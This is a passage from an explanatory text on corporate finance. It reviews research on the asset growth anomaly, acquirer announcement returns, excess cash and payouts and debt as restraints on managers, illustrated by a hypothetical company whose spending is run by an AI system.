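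If empire-building caused the gap, it should be larger in countries that protect shareholders badly. If investors' mistakes caused it, it should be larger where share prices are less accurate. The cost-of-capital explanation predicts a larger gap where prices are more accurate, because managers can respond to their cost of capital only if prices reflect it. Watanabe and colleagues ran 72 regressions, each pairing a measure of market efficiency with a measure suggested by one of the other explanations. Greater efficiency was associated with a larger gap in all 72, and the association was statistically significant in 64. Legal protection for shareholders mostly made no difference, though one index of protection against self-dealing by controlling shareholders was associated with a smaller gap in some tests, as the empire-building explanation predicts.

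Titman, Wei and Xie, who had proposed the empire-building explanation, came to a similar conclusion in *Market Development and the Asset Growth Effect* (2013). They found that the gap was larger in countries with more developed financial markets and unrelated to corporate governance, and they called the evidence inconsistent with bad governance and overinvestment as the cause. This carries extra weight because it went against their own earlier reading of the American data.

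A defender of that earlier reading can reply that country averages reveal little about differences among companies within one country, which is where the evidence on cash flow and debt came from. Watanabe and colleagues also found that changes in a country's market efficiency over time were not associated with changes in its gap, although a direct effect of efficiency might be expected to appear there. Huang and Sun, in *Equity financing restrictions and the asset growth effect*, attribute the differences between countries to legal limits on issuing and buying back shares, which predicted the size of the gap better than legal systems or market development did. Their result is consistent with both explanations, because freedom to issue shares lets a company invest when its cost of capital is low and also lets its managers sell overpriced shares. On balance, the international evidence makes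 empire-building an unlikely main cause of the anomaly, but it does not rule it out among the cash-rich American companies of 2004.

### Whether the gap has survived

Cooper, Gulen and Ion extended the American data to 2016 and still found that asset growth predicted lower returns among tiny, small and large companies alike. Their averages include the early decades, when the gap was widest. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, separated the periods. They took about 200 published anomalies and calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the shares each one favored and betting against the others. The table shows the median monthly return across all of these anomalies, before trading costs:

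| Period | All companies | Without the smallest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| After 2005 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

"Without the smallest" means roughly the 3,000 largest companies, which make up 90 percent of the market's value. Among them, the 36 anomalies based on investment or growth earned a median of 0.06 percent a month after 2005, or about 0.7 percent a year. Chance could account for nearly all of the remaining differences between anomalies. If every true return were zero, the anomalies' t-statistics (each return divided by its margin of error) would have a variance of about 1, and Chen and Welch measured 1.09. The gap has therefore practically disappeared among large companies, and what remains of the published anomalies is mostly among very small ones.

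Chen and Welch think that the anomalies were real and that investors traded them away, helped by the publication of the research and by cheaper trading. Their view counts against the cost-of-capital explanation, since a return that shareholders require should not disappear when research about it is published. It also makes the fall after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act harder to interpret, because trading became much cheaper in the same years. It does not show that fast-growing companies have stopped wasting money, because investors may have learned to recognize the waste early. Researchers can keep testing the relationship between growth and returns, because Fama and French, in *Detail for Portfolios Formed on Investment*, still publish returns for companies sorted each June by asset growth, most recently through September 2026.

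### One company and the average

Even at its strongest, the anomaly was little help in predicting any one company's returns. Watanabe and colleagues measured how much share prices move for reasons unrelated to the market, and the average across countries was about 3 percent a day, or about 48 percent over a year. If returns follow a bell curve and the average gap in returns between the fastest-growing tenth of companies and the slowest is 13 percent a year, a company picked from the fastest tenth would do worse than one picked from the slowest about 58 percent of the time. With a gap of 0.7 percent, it would do worse about 50.4 percent of the time.

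Hartwell might not belong in the fastest-growing group. In the American data, the average growth rates of the top and bottom tenths differed by 136 percentage points. No company can shrink by more than 100 percent, so the top tenth must have grown by at least 36 percent on average, while Hartwell grew by 25 percent. Many companies in that group were also young and had just sold new shares, whereas Hartwell paid for its growth out of profit.

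Hartwell's shareholders can learn more from the circumstances in which growth did worst. Like many of the companies in those circumstances, Hartwell pays for its expansion out of a large cash flow, so there is reason to examine its spending more closely than its growth rate alone would justify. The historical averages also come from companies run by people and may not hold for AI-run ones. An investor with shares in several hundred AI-run companies could rank them by growth every June and see whether the fastest growers disappoint, but the owners of one company would have to look at what its new assets earn.

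## What do acquisitions reveal about managers' aims?

Hartwell's AI system has been buying companies as well as servers. Owners can examine an acquisition more easily than most spending, because a listed company announces it on a particular day, often with the price, and its share price reacts within hours. Acquisitions should also appeal to an empire-builder, since they enlarge an organization faster than hiring or construction. For about fifty years, economists have used the market's reaction to a deal to judge whether it was good for the buyer's shareholders.

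### How an announcement return works

Suppose that Hartwell, with a market value of $1 billion, agrees to pay $50 million in cash for a maker of parcel lockers. Its share price would have moved a little that week even without the deal, because most shares rise and fall with the market. Researchers estimate the usual relationship from several months of earlier trading:

Expected return = α + β × market return

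β is how far the shares typically move when the market moves by 1 percent, and α is their average return when the market stands still. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days, in case the news leaked early or investors needed time to think, and call the total the announcement return. If Hartwell's α is zero and its β is 1.2, the calculation looks like this:

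| Day | Hartwell's return | Market return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | +0.4% | +0.5% | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Announcement | −2.2% | −0.5% | −0.6% | −1.6% |
| Day after | +1.0% | +1.0% | +1.2% | −0.2% |
| Total | | | | −2.0% |

A 2 percent fall in Hartwell's $1 billion market value is a loss of $20 million. In the usual interpretation, the old share price already included what investors expected from the rest of the business, so only the deal is new, and the change in market value equals the deal's net present value. On this reading, investors believe that Hartwell is paying $50 million for something worth $30 million to it. The shareholders get this estimate within days, without needing to know what the AI system was trying to achieve.

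### Which buyers lose

Most buyers don't lose much. In *Corporate Governance and Acquirer Returns*, Masulis, Wang and Xie (2005) studied 3,333 acquisitions by American companies between 1990 and 2003 and found that the buyers' shareholders gained an average of 0.2 percent over the five days around the announcement. Shareholders lost about 1.5 percent when their company bought another listed company and gained about 1.4 percent when it bought a subsidiary from another firm.

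According to Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2005), in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion around acquisition announcements from 1998 through 2001, or 12 cents for every dollar spent. In all of the 1980s, they lost $7 billion, or 1.6 cents per dollar. A small number of deals by companies with extremely high valuations caused the later loss, and without those deals shareholders would have gained. These were not the firms Jensen worried about most, since a high valuation usually means that investors see plenty of opportunities.

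A buyer can also lose on a deal that creates value overall. One of several studies that Maloney (2004) lists covers 1971 to 1982. In it, the shares of the companies being bought rose about 27 percent and the buyers' shares fell about 1.5 percent. The two together gained 3.7 percent, so the sellers received more than the entire gain.

Jensen's theory predicts that managers with spare cash will make worse acquisitions. *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions* (Harford 1999) found that cash-rich buyers destroyed seven cents of value for every dollar of excess cash they held. They were more likely to buy companies outside their own industry, their targets were less likely to attract other bidders, and their operating performance declined abnormally after the deals.

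The theory also implies that managers will buy more carelessly when they are hard to remove. Masulis and colleagues counted each company's antitakeover provisions, which are rules that make it harder to buy the company against its managers' wishes, such as letting shareholders elect only part of the board each year. Each extra provision went with an announcement return about 0.1 percentage points lower. The best-defended companies had about ten more provisions than the least defended, so their returns were about one point lower. Buyers had higher returns if they were in more competitive industries, or if their chief executive and chairman were different people.

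Bad managers might adopt these defenses because they expect to make bad deals. To check, the researchers looked only at companies that had gone public before 1990, most of which had adopted their defenses well before the deals, and the pattern held. It also held after they controlled for the chief executive's quality, measured by the company's earlier performance. This is better evidence of self-interest than an average loss alone, because there is no obvious reason for honest mistakes to become more common when a manager is harder to dismiss.

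However, some of their other results don't fit. Executives with more shares and options did not make significantly better deals, and a buyer's free cash flow made no significant difference either. *Do Poorly Governed Acquirers Transfer Wealth to Targets in Cross-Border Acquisitions?* reports that when American companies bought foreign ones, badly governed buyers had higher announcement returns, although they paid higher premiums.

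Bad purchases also seem to have attracted takeover bids. Mitchell and Lehn (1990), in *Do Bad Bidders Become Good Targets?*, found that companies that later became targets had made acquisitions that reduced their own market value, while other companies' acquisitions had raised theirs. The targets' worst purchases were the ones that they or their new owners later sold. The study followed 1,158 corporations from 1980 to mid-1988, according to *The Value of Corporate Takeovers*.

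Alexandridis, Antypas and Travlos (2017), in *Value creation from M&As*, found that buyers gained more after 2009 than ever before, even when they bought listed companies, and that paying in shares no longer destroyed value. Buyers gained an average of $62 million around the announcement of deals worth at least $500 million, which researchers usually associate with worse agency problems. After 2009, an owner who treated every very large deal as a warning sign because of the losses of 1998 to 2001 would have been wrong about the typical deal.

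### Companies that keep buying

A manager who buys one company after another looks like an empire-builder, and many studies have found that the announcement returns of such serial acquirers decline from deal to deal. Researchers often attributed the decline to hubris, the idea that early successes make executives overconfident. In 2009, Nihat Aktas, Eric de Bodt and Richard Roll challenged this explanation by showing mathematically that returns should also decline if a rational chief executive learns from each deal. A buyer that has become better at judging targets faces less risk and can bid more, so it wins more often and keeps less of the gain each time.

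Returns on successive acquisitions also decline when a loyal manager buys the best targets first. Suppose Hartwell finds five companies. Four would be worth $10 million, $6 million, $3 million and $1 million more to it than they cost, and the fifth would be worth $2 million less. Hartwell should buy the first four, in that order, because all four would benefit the shareholders even though each would add less than the one before. An empire-builder would buy the fifth as well, so owners should look for deals that lose money rather than for declining returns.

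Investors may also expect later deals before they are announced. If they already think there is an 80 percent chance that Hartwell will buy the locker company, its market value has fallen by $16 million before the announcement, and the announcement return will reflect only the remaining $4 million. *Revisiting Acquirer returns* sorted buyers into five groups by how predictable their bids were and found that average returns fell steadily as bids became easier to predict. Declining returns could therefore come from investors learning about the buyer, even if all its deals were equally good.

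Andrey Golubov, Alfred Yawson and Huizhong Zhang found in 2015 that the buyer's identity explained as much of the variation in announcement returns as all the usual features of the company and the deal combined. Good returns tended to persist, even after a change of chief executive, but bad ones persisted less. Because some frequent buyers keep doing well, frequent buying alone is a poor warning sign.

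### Honest error and overpriced shares

Richard Roll proposed in 1986 that overconfidence, not self-interest, explains why buyers overpay. Suppose the stock market values a company at $40 million and ten possible buyers each estimate its worth. Those with estimates below $40 million make no offer, so nobody sees their mistakes. Among those who bid, the one with the highest estimate usually wins. If the market price was right, the winner has overpaid, although its managers may believe the deal is good for shareholders.

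In its pure form, this theory implies that the target's gain is the buyer's loss and the two companies together gain nothing. But studies in Maloney's table found combined gains, such as 7.4 percent for deals from 1963 to 1984 and 3.6 percent for deals in the 1990s, so overconfidence cannot fully explain these deals. It could still explain why buyers give up so much of the gain.

Malmendier and Tate had inferred overconfidence from executives' reluctance to cash in their stock options, and in 2008 they applied the idea to mergers. They found that the odds of making an acquisition were 65 percent higher for overconfident chief executives. The market's reaction to their deals averaged −0.9 percent, compared with about −0.1 percent for other executives. The effect was strongest when the company bought outside its own industry and could pay without raising outside money. Jensen predicted the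 worst deals in these same conditions, so it is hard to distinguish overconfidence from his explanation using the deals alone.

Overconfidence also varies over time. *How have M&As Changed?* found that deals by frequent buyers were 35 percent less common in the merger wave of 2003 to 2007 than in that of the 1990s, and that executives scored lower on Malmendier and Tate's measure of overconfidence.

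A third explanation is that the buyer's share price falls because it pays in shares. Managers who think their company's shares are overpriced have a reason to pay with them instead of cash, because the seller then gets a smaller part of the company than it would if the shares were priced at their true value. Investors know this, so the price falls when a company announces such a deal. The fall corrects the earlier overpricing and is little evidence of whether the purchase was a good one. The buyer's shareholders may even be better off, if the price would have fallen further without the deal.

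Lie and Liu, in *Corporate Cash Holdings and Acquisitions* (2018), tested this on 2,785 American deals from 1985 to 2015. Buyers that paid cash gained 1.0 percent on average, while those that paid in shares lost 2.8 percent. Like Harford, who had used 487 deals from 1977 to 1993, they found that cash-rich buyers had lower announcement returns. But this was true only when the buyer paid entirely in shares, not in cash deals, where the effect should be strongest under Jensen's theory. Investors may have reasoned that a company with plenty of cash would pay in shares only if its shares were overpriced. Cash-rich firms were no more likely to make acquisitions, and buyers that had held more cash improved their operating performance more afterwards, the opposite of what Harford had found.

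This larger and newer sample weakens the case that cash-rich managers waste money on acquisitions. But it covers only purchases of listed companies, and managers who want a bigger company can also pay for acquisitions with shares. Lie and Liu give the example of WorldCom, an American telecommunications company that grew this way.

### Does the share price measure the deal?

All of this evidence relies on announcement returns, which may be a poorer measure of value creation than economists thought. Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen (2020), in *The (Missing) Relation Between Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, examined 47,543 deals that American companies announced between 1980 and 2018. They recorded whether the buyer completed the deal, how its profitability changed over the following six years, and whether it wrote down the goodwill within five years. Goodwill is the part of the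 purchase price that exceeds the fair value of the target's identifiable assets, and a buyer that writes it down is admitting that the target is no longer worth what it paid. Buyers wrote down goodwill after about 15 percent of the deals for which the researchers could check.

Announcement returns over the usual short windows had almost no correlation with these outcomes, ranging from −0.01 to 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But the write-downs and the two measures of profitability were all correlated with each other, at 0.13 or more. The researchers then split the deals by decade, industry and thousands of combinations of features, and found no group in which announcement returns reliably predicted how deals turned out.

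They think the reason is that a company does not buy another at random. It may have lost a customer, failed to develop a product or hired an ambitious new executive, and the announcement gives investors a hint of this. The change in market value is then the sum of two amounts:

Change in market value = value of the deal + news about the buyer

Investors might infer from Hartwell's purchase of the locker company that Hartwell's own route-planning business has stopped growing. If that news lowers Hartwell's market value by $25 million and the deal itself adds $5 million, its market value will fall by $20 million, just as it would if the deal itself had lost $20 million in value.

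When a company announces an acquisition, its share price can reflect news about the buyer that is worth far more than the deal. Ben-David's *The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, a summary of the version that the *Journal of Finance* published in 2026, compares two purchases by Microsoft. Its shares rose 2.42 percent when it announced that it would buy the games company Activision Blizzard for $68 billion, and 2.25 percent when it bought CyberX for $160 million. Taken literally, the second figure means that a $160 million purchase created $33.5 billion in value. In 91 percent of 140 acquisitions by the network equipment maker Cisco, the implied gain or loss was larger than the purchase price. Across all the deals, the dollar change in market value followed the size of the buyer 6 to 13 times more closely than the size of the deal.

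Ben-David and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between announcement returns and deals' later results, even after testing three objections from defenders of the measure. If investors expected a deal, the price moved before the announcement, so the researchers removed deals that had appeared in rumors and began the measurement 41 trading days earlier. If investors doubted that a deal would close, the price moved only part of the way, so the researchers looked separately at deals that were very likely to close. Managers may also cancel the deals that investors dislike or work harder to rescue them, and then the worst reactions would not lead to the worst results. Managers who completed the deals investors liked and canceled the others would have earned about 5 percent less over five years than those who did the opposite.

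Later outcomes are also hard to measure. A target worth 5 percent of the buyer barely changes the buyer's profitability, and managers have some choice over when to write down goodwill. This noise would weaken any correlation. But the researchers predicted the same noisy outcomes reasonably well from facts known on the day of the announcement, such as the buyer's size and the deal's relative size. Over five years, buyers this method ranked in the top 30 percent outperformed those in the bottom 30 percent by 8 to 11 percentage points. Ranking them by announcement return gave a gap of less than 3 points.

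Older evidence partly supports the traditional view. In 1992, Steven Kaplan and Michael Weisbach found that announcement returns had been lower for 37 acquisitions that the buyers later sold at a loss than for 71 that they sold at a gain. The worst deals in Mitchell and Lehn's study were also later sold off. Ben-David and colleagues found a significant link between announcement returns and profitability over the next three years for deals from 1980 to 1990, but not for later decades. Announcement returns may have contained more information about deals when economists first adopted them.

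*Winning by Losing* (Malmendier, Moretti and Peters, 2012) compares companies that bid for the same target in close contests, using the losers' performance to estimate how the winners would have done without the deal. Winners and losers had performed alike before the contest, but over the next three years the losers' shares outperformed the winners' by 24 percent. Announcement returns did not reveal this difference. Contests push prices up, so the result may not apply to ordinary deals, but it means that a mild market reaction does not prove a purchase was sound.

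### What remains of the sign

A single announcement return is weak evidence about a manager. The three-day returns in Ben-David and colleagues' sample had a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points, so Hartwell's −2.0 percent is well within the usual range. Averaging over thousands of deals removes most of this random variation, but the average still reflects news about the buyer. Of the 16 types of deal they compared, the one with the highest average announcement return, 2.8 percent, had the worst later results. These were large purchases of private companies by small buyers that did not pay entirely in cash, and 25 percent of them led to a write-down, compared with 15 percent of all deals.

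Masulis and colleagues found that investors marked down companies well defended against takeover when those companies announced acquisitions. Investors may have taken the purchases as a sign that managers were building an empire, which is what an owner would want to know. But they may also have been reacting to bad news about the companies' existing business, and the two explanations can't be separated using the share price.

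The features of a deal are a better guide. Ben-David and colleagues found that purchases tended to turn out worse when they were outside the buyer's industry or large relative to the buyer. Hartwell's purchase is outside its industry but equals only 5 percent of its market value, so the warning is weak. Hartwell's shareholders could also ask what the AI system thought the locker company was worth before it made an offer. If the system estimated $60 million and the company turns out to be worth $30 million, it made an error. But if it estimated $30 million and paid $50 million anyway, overconfidence cannot explain the purchase.

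## Is a large pile of retained cash a warning sign?

It would be better for an owner to notice the cash while it is still in the bank than to learn about the problem after a bad acquisition, and listed companies regularly publish their balances. A cash balance can hold the surplus of many years, whereas free cash flow in Jensen's sense is one year's surplus. Hartwell has already spent the $95 million it kept this year, so it might hold only $25 million in cash.

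### How much cash is normal

Every company needs some cash. It saves the cost of raising money for each purchase, and it lets a company keep investing through a bad year, when outside money may be expensive. But cash usually earns little, and the company pays tax on the interest before its shareholders are taxed again. A loyal manager would add cash only until the cost of holding another dollar equaled its benefit.

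Nobody can observe that point directly, so Opler, Pinkowitz and colleagues (1999), in *The determinants and implications of corporate cash holdings*, estimated it from what companies actually hold. They used about 87,000 annual observations of American companies from 1971 to 1994, leaving out banks and utilities. For each company they calculated cash, including securities it could sell quickly, as a share of all its other assets. A regression then predicted this ratio from the company's size, debt, cash flow, research spending and growth opportunities, the riskiness of cash flows in its industry, and a few other features. The remainder is excess cash:

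Excess cash = cash held − cash predicted

Companies with risky cash flows or good growth opportunities held more cash, and large companies held less. By the study's estimates, a company with no debt would hold about twice as much cash as an otherwise identical one with debt equal to 24 percent of its assets, the sample median.

Hartwell has total assets of $475 million, of which $25 million is cash and $450 million is other assets. If the regression predicts a ratio of cash to other assets of 16 percent, normal cash is $72 million. Hartwell holds $47 million less than that, so its cash looks low on this measure.

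Like Richardson's remainder, excess cash averages zero across companies each year, so it cannot show that companies as a group hold too much. The prediction for a single company can also be far from what informed people think prudent. Opler and colleagues calculated that over $3.9 billion of the $5.1 billion that the carmaker Chrysler held in 1994 was excess, which leaves about $1.2 billion as normal. In February 1996, Kirk Kerkorian, an investor who had been trying to take over Chrysler, agreed to a settlement in which the company promised to return any cash above $7.5 billion, about six times the model's figure.

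### Reasons to hold more

American companies hold much more cash than they used to. The median listed company had 5.4 percent of its assets in cash in 1990 and over 12 percent in 2003, according to an early draft of Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's *Corporate Governance and the Value of Cash Holdings* (2005). In 2009, Thomas Bates, Kathleen Kahle and René Stulz attributed the rise mainly to caution. Companies had riskier cash flows, held less inventory that they could sell in an emergency, and did more research. The three economists found no consistent evidence that conflicts between managers and shareholders were responsible.

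Companies that do research have good reason to keep cash in reserve. Outsiders find research especially hard to judge, so a company that runs short of money halfway through a project may have to sell shares at a steep discount or abandon the work.

A dollar in the bank can be worth more than a dollar to a company that would otherwise have to raise outside money. If Hartwell had to raise money to enter a new city, and fees and discounts took 8 percent of it, Hartwell would need to raise about $1.09 to spend $1.00. Each dollar it already had would save it from raising that $1.09. A company that cannot raise money on ordinary terms may value a dollar even more highly. When a company has more cash than it can use, its shareholders benefit only when it pays the money out. If they owe 15 percent tax on the payment, a dollar inside the company is worth 85 cents to them. This discount can arise even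 if managers are loyal, so it doesn't prove that they waste cash. *Existing Methods Provide Unreliable Estimates of the Marginal Value of Cash* (Halford, McConnell and colleagues, 2020) derives the $1.09 and 85-cent figures as benchmarks.

### What investors think a dollar of cash is worth

If investors expect managers to waste cash, they should pay less for it. The usual method of measuring this comes from Faulkender and Wang (2006), in *Corporate Financial Policy and the Value of Cash*. They compared each company's share return over a year with the return on companies of similar size and similar market value relative to book value, and asked how much of the difference went with a change in cash:

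Excess return = a + b₁ΔC + b₂(C × ΔC) + b₃(L × ΔC) + other changes

ΔC is the change in cash over the year and C is the cash held at the start, both divided by the company's market value at the start. L is debt as a share of debt plus market value. The other terms control for changes in earnings, other assets, research spending, interest and dividends, and for new financing. Because the share return and the change in cash are both fractions of the same market value, the result can be read in dollars:

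Value of an extra dollar = b₁ + b₂C + b₃L

Hartwell's market value is $1 billion. If it ended the year with $10 million more cash than an otherwise identical company, and its shares returned 0.6 percentage points more, investors would have added $6 million to its value, or 60 cents for each extra dollar of cash.

Faulkender and Wang found that an extra dollar of cash held by a company is worth 94 cents to its shareholders on average. It is worth less when the company already has plenty of cash or can raise money easily, and when it has heavy debts, because some of the benefit then goes to lenders.

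Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith (2007), in *Corporate governance and the value of cash holdings*, added a comparison between well and badly governed American companies, using data from 1990 to 2003. They measured governance in two ways, by counting rules that protect managers from a takeover and by adding up the stakes of large institutional shareholders, and compared the best third of companies with the worst third. Halford and colleagues later tried to reproduce the results. The table gives the value of an extra dollar of cash in each study:

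| Governance measure | Study | Badly governed | Well governed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover protection | Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith | $0.42 | $1.62 |
| Takeover protection | Halford and colleagues | $0.88 | $1.23 |
| Large shareholders | Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith | $0.88 | $1.27 |
| Large shareholders | Halford and colleagues | $1.22 | $1.37 |

Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson (2006), in *Does the Contribution of Corporate Cash Holdings and Dividends to Firm Value...*, found a similar pattern across countries, with cash adding much less to a company's value where the law protects investors poorly. They were testing a slightly different worry, that controlling shareholders will take the cash for themselves, but the investors' reasoning is the same.

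The dollar figures are hard to believe. If a dollar of cash is worth $1.62 to a typical well-governed company, raising money must cost that company at least 38 percent of the amount raised. Halford and colleagues note that an established company usually pays 6 to 8 percent to issue shares, and even a company going public pays about 25 percent. They could get close to $1.62 only by leaving extreme values in the data, and the gap between companies with and without large shareholders then disappeared.

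They also devised a simple test of the method. A dollar should be worth the same whether a company has just gained it or just lost it. The method valued it at $1.07 when cash was rising and 15 cents when cash was falling. For companies whose cash rose one year and fell the next, or the reverse, the estimate changed about sevenfold in a year. The likely reason is that changes in cash coincide with other news about the company, the same problem that undermines announcement returns for acquisitions. A company's cash often rises because business is going well, and its shares rise for that reason too.

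Dasgupta, Li and Li (2022), in a draft of *The Marginal Value of Cash*, trace the fault to the control variables. Money that comes in from operations or new financing must go into cash, other assets or dividends. Once the regression holds the other items fixed, an extra dollar of cash must have come from operations. The method therefore measures the value of an extra dollar of cash flow, and a company with higher cash flow this year will probably have higher cash flow next year too. They built a model of a manager who diverts some cash and receives a bonus linked to profit, and fitted it to American data. In that model an extra dollar of cash is worth almost exactly a dollar to shareholders, and the manager's private benefits reduce that value by little more than one cent.

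That estimate depends on what the model assumes managers want, and a manager who likes to buy companies might waste more than one who pays himself a bonus. The results have also been unstable. The 2022 draft of *The Marginal Value of Cash* reported that an extra dollar is worth more at companies with large cash stocks, while the published version reports that it is worth less.

A windfall gives a cleaner test because it brings in money without revealing much about the business. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer of eleven companies that received one. All had a Tobin's q well below one, so a loyal manager would probably have paid the money out. Most of the managers instead used it in ways that looked self-serving, and the median company's shareholders gained only 30 cents for each dollar received. Eleven companies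 are too few to give a reliable average, but the result fits Jensen's theory better than any of the larger studies. Overall, the evidence suggests that investors discount cash in badly governed companies with poor prospects. It does not establish by how much, and the method is far too noisy for an owner to use on one company.

### Companies that spend the cash

Jensen's theory implies that managers with a large cash balance will eventually spend it on bad projects. Opler and colleagues found little evidence of this. They divided companies with excess cash into four groups. Excess cash averaged 1.2 percent of other assets in the lowest group and 58 percent in the highest, yet capital spending was only about 1.4 percentage points higher in the highest group. Companies with poor growth opportunities, where the theory predicts the most waste, showed no stronger tendency to spend their cash on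 equipment. Acquisitions rose slightly with excess cash, but so did payments to shareholders of companies with poor opportunities.

Many companies kept the money. Of those that entered the top quarter for excess cash, 39 percent were in it five years later. When a company dropped from the top quarter to the bottom within a year, operating losses were usually the main cause. This may be harmless, since covering losses is one of the reasons to hold cash. But Opler and colleagues suggest that the cash could also let managers put off changes that a company in trouble needs to make. In that case, it would do harm even if none of it were spent on new projects.

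In the 1994 data, governance did not predict which companies hoarded cash, and companies protected against takeover held no more than others. A 2008 study of American companies by Jarrad Harford, Sattar Mansi and William Maxwell, as summarized by Ammann, Oesch and Schmid (2011), found that badly governed companies hold less cash than well-governed ones and that, among companies with plenty of cash, the badly governed ones spend it faster.

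In a 2005 draft, Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith followed companies for five years after they had excess cash. The median company with strong takeover protection used up more than half of the excess, while companies with weak protection kept theirs. Spending cash isn't bad in itself, so they also looked at profits. Among companies that drew down their excess, those that started with more earned lower returns on assets the following year, but good governance canceled this effect. Badly governed companies thus have low balances at least partly because their managers waste cash, as owners fear.

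Hartwell's accounts show how misleading this can be. Suppose the AI system had left the $55 million in the bank instead of buying servers and agents. Hartwell would then hold $80 million in cash and $395 million in other assets. At the same predicted ratio of 16 percent, normal cash would be about $63 million, so the company would have $17 million of excess cash. The measure would flag that excess but does not flag the purchase, even though shareholders would be roughly $3 million better off without it, ignoring tax on the interest, because the servers and agents are worth $3 million less than they cost.

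A large cash balance is a reason to ask what the money is for, though the question still matters when the balance is small. Owners learn more from a sharp drop in the balance, because they can then check whether the money covered losses, went to shareholders or bought something, and how much any purchase later earned.

### Japan's campaign against idle cash

Japan has tried to act on this warning sign across a whole stock market. Its listed companies have long been known for holding large amounts of cash, and many trade for less than their book value. Since 2015, listed companies have been subject to a corporate governance code, though they can depart from most of its provisions if they explain why.

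In March 2023 the Tokyo Stock Exchange asked companies in its two main market sections to work out their cost of capital, compare it with what they earn, and publish a plan for improvement. From January 2024 it listed the companies that had responded, which put pressure on the rest. In 2025 the Financial Services Agency, Japan's financial regulator, proposed going further. Under its revision of the code, planned for 2026, boards would examine whether they were making good use of the company's resources, including cash.

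The exchange's request is the better of the two for detecting self-serving managers, because it covers whether the company earns its cost of capital. Managers asked about idle cash can give an acceptable answer by returning the money, as Jensen recommended, or by spending it on projects that earn too little. The regulator wants more investment as well as higher payouts, and the American evidence suggests that badly governed companies need no encouragement to spend. Hartwell's board could truthfully reply that its cash was not idle, because the AI system had already spent the $55 million on servers and agents.

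## Do dividends, buybacks and debt keep surplus cash under control?

Hartwell's board would have no such spending to explain if the company had to pay out its surplus before the AI system could spend it. Companies return cash to shareholders through regular dividends and through buybacks, in which they buy their own shares from anyone willing to sell. They can also borrow, pay the money to shareholders, and use later surpluses to repay the lenders. Jensen expected all of these to restrain managers. If he was right, a low payout could be a warning sign, but only at a company with a surplus.

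### Going back to investors

Jensen argued that payouts make managers more likely to need new money from outside investors. In *Managers' Discretion and Investors' Welfare* (1984), the legal scholar Frank Easterbrook wrote that managers who need money offer investors outside directors, audits and loan contracts that limit what managers can do, because investors will otherwise pay less for the company's shares and bonds. A company that can fund itself from its own profits does not have to make such promises again. In another article that year, Easterbrook used this to explain why many companies pay dividends and raise new money at about the same time, which otherwise seems to waste money on fees.

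Suppose Hartwell pays out all $60 million of its free cash flow and then tries to raise $55 million for its servers and agents. Investors who buy new shares should notice that the purchase is worth only $52 million, and they will pay less for the shares. A lender has less reason to care, because a company that earns $100 million a year can repay $55 million whatever the servers bring in. Lenders mostly check whether a company can repay them, so they may miss a project that earns less than the cost of capital.

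This weakens Easterbrook's argument, because companies that pay out and raise money in the same year nearly always borrow the money. *Financing Payouts* (Farre-Mensa, Michaely and Schmalz, 2024) found that 43 percent of American listed companies making payouts in a given year between 1989 and 2019 also raised money that year. Borrowing financed 30 percent of the cash paid out, and new shares less than 3 percent. The companies seem to borrow mainly to save tax by deducting the interest and to keep up their level of debt without running down their cash.

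Growing companies with good opportunities were the most likely to borrow for payouts. Slow-growing companies with poor opportunities, which worried Jensen most, tended to use their own money, so payouts rarely make them raise money from investors. Payouts can still restrain these companies by leaving them less cash to waste.

An owner also has to subtract from the payout any new money the company raises. Hartwell could pay out $60 million, borrow $55 million and still buy the servers, and its payout would look twelve times as large as it does now.

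### How firmly each method binds a manager

The methods differ in what happens when a manager would rather keep the money:

| Method | What the company commits to | If it stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dividend | No legal duty, but investors expect it to continue | The share price usually falls sharply |
| Buyback | Usually permission to buy up to some amount | Often very little |
| Debt | Fixed payments on fixed dates | Lenders can go to court |

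Many companies complete only part of the buybacks they announce. That flexibility helps a company whose needs are hard to predict, but it makes a buyback announcement a weak commitment. *Payout policy, financial flexibility, and agency costs of free cash flow* (Oded, 2020) models the choice between dividends and buybacks. In the model, dividends prevent waste by forcing cash out, but the company then underinvests if it turns out to need the money. Buybacks get cash out because insiders, who know more about the company than other investors, can profit from them. Hartwell's AI system owns no shares, so it doesn't have this incentive to buy them back.

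Debt limits a manager's spending only if the company pays out the borrowed money. If Hartwell borrows $300 million at 8 percent, pays it all to shareholders, and repays the loan in ten equal annual installments, each installment is about $44.7 million. That leaves the AI system about $15.3 million of the $60 million a year it could otherwise spend as it liked.

Jensen supported this idea with evidence from share prices. When companies exchanged new debt for their own common shares, the price of the remaining shares rose by an average of 21.9 percent over two days. When they exchanged new shares for debt, the share price fell by an average of 9.9 percent. When companies sold debt and kept the cash, their share prices tended to fall, as his theory predicts. Tax savings on interest explain part of the rise. Managers who expect high earnings are also more willing to commit to fixed payments,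 so investors may read the exchange as a sign of good earnings ahead.

Leveraged buyouts, in which a small group buys a company mostly with borrowed money, take the idea furthest. Jensen reported that debt of ten times the owners' stake was not uncommon, and that top managers often received 15 to 20 percent of the shares. He wrote that fewer than a handful of the buyouts had ended in bankruptcy by 1986, but that a thorough test would require another recession. A recession began in 1990, and in 1993 Steven Kaplan and Jeremy Stein reported that many of the large buyouts from the late 1980s had defaulted, while very few from the first half of the decade had.

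Debt can also hurt a company that doesn't default. If Hartwell's profit before loan payments drops from $100 million to $70 million, it has $25.3 million left after the installment, and $14.7 million of its $40 million of good projects go unfunded unless it can raise more money. A company in deeper trouble may be unable to raise it, as Stewart Myers showed in 1977. Suppose a company owes $100 million next year and its assets will be worth only $80 million. A project that costs $10 million and returns $15 million would bring the total to $95 million, all of which would go to the lenders. Shareholders would get nothing back for funding the project, so they would refuse. Heavy debt is therefore a good remedy for a company with steady cash and few opportunities, but it is dangerous for almost any other company.

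### What investors learn from a dividend

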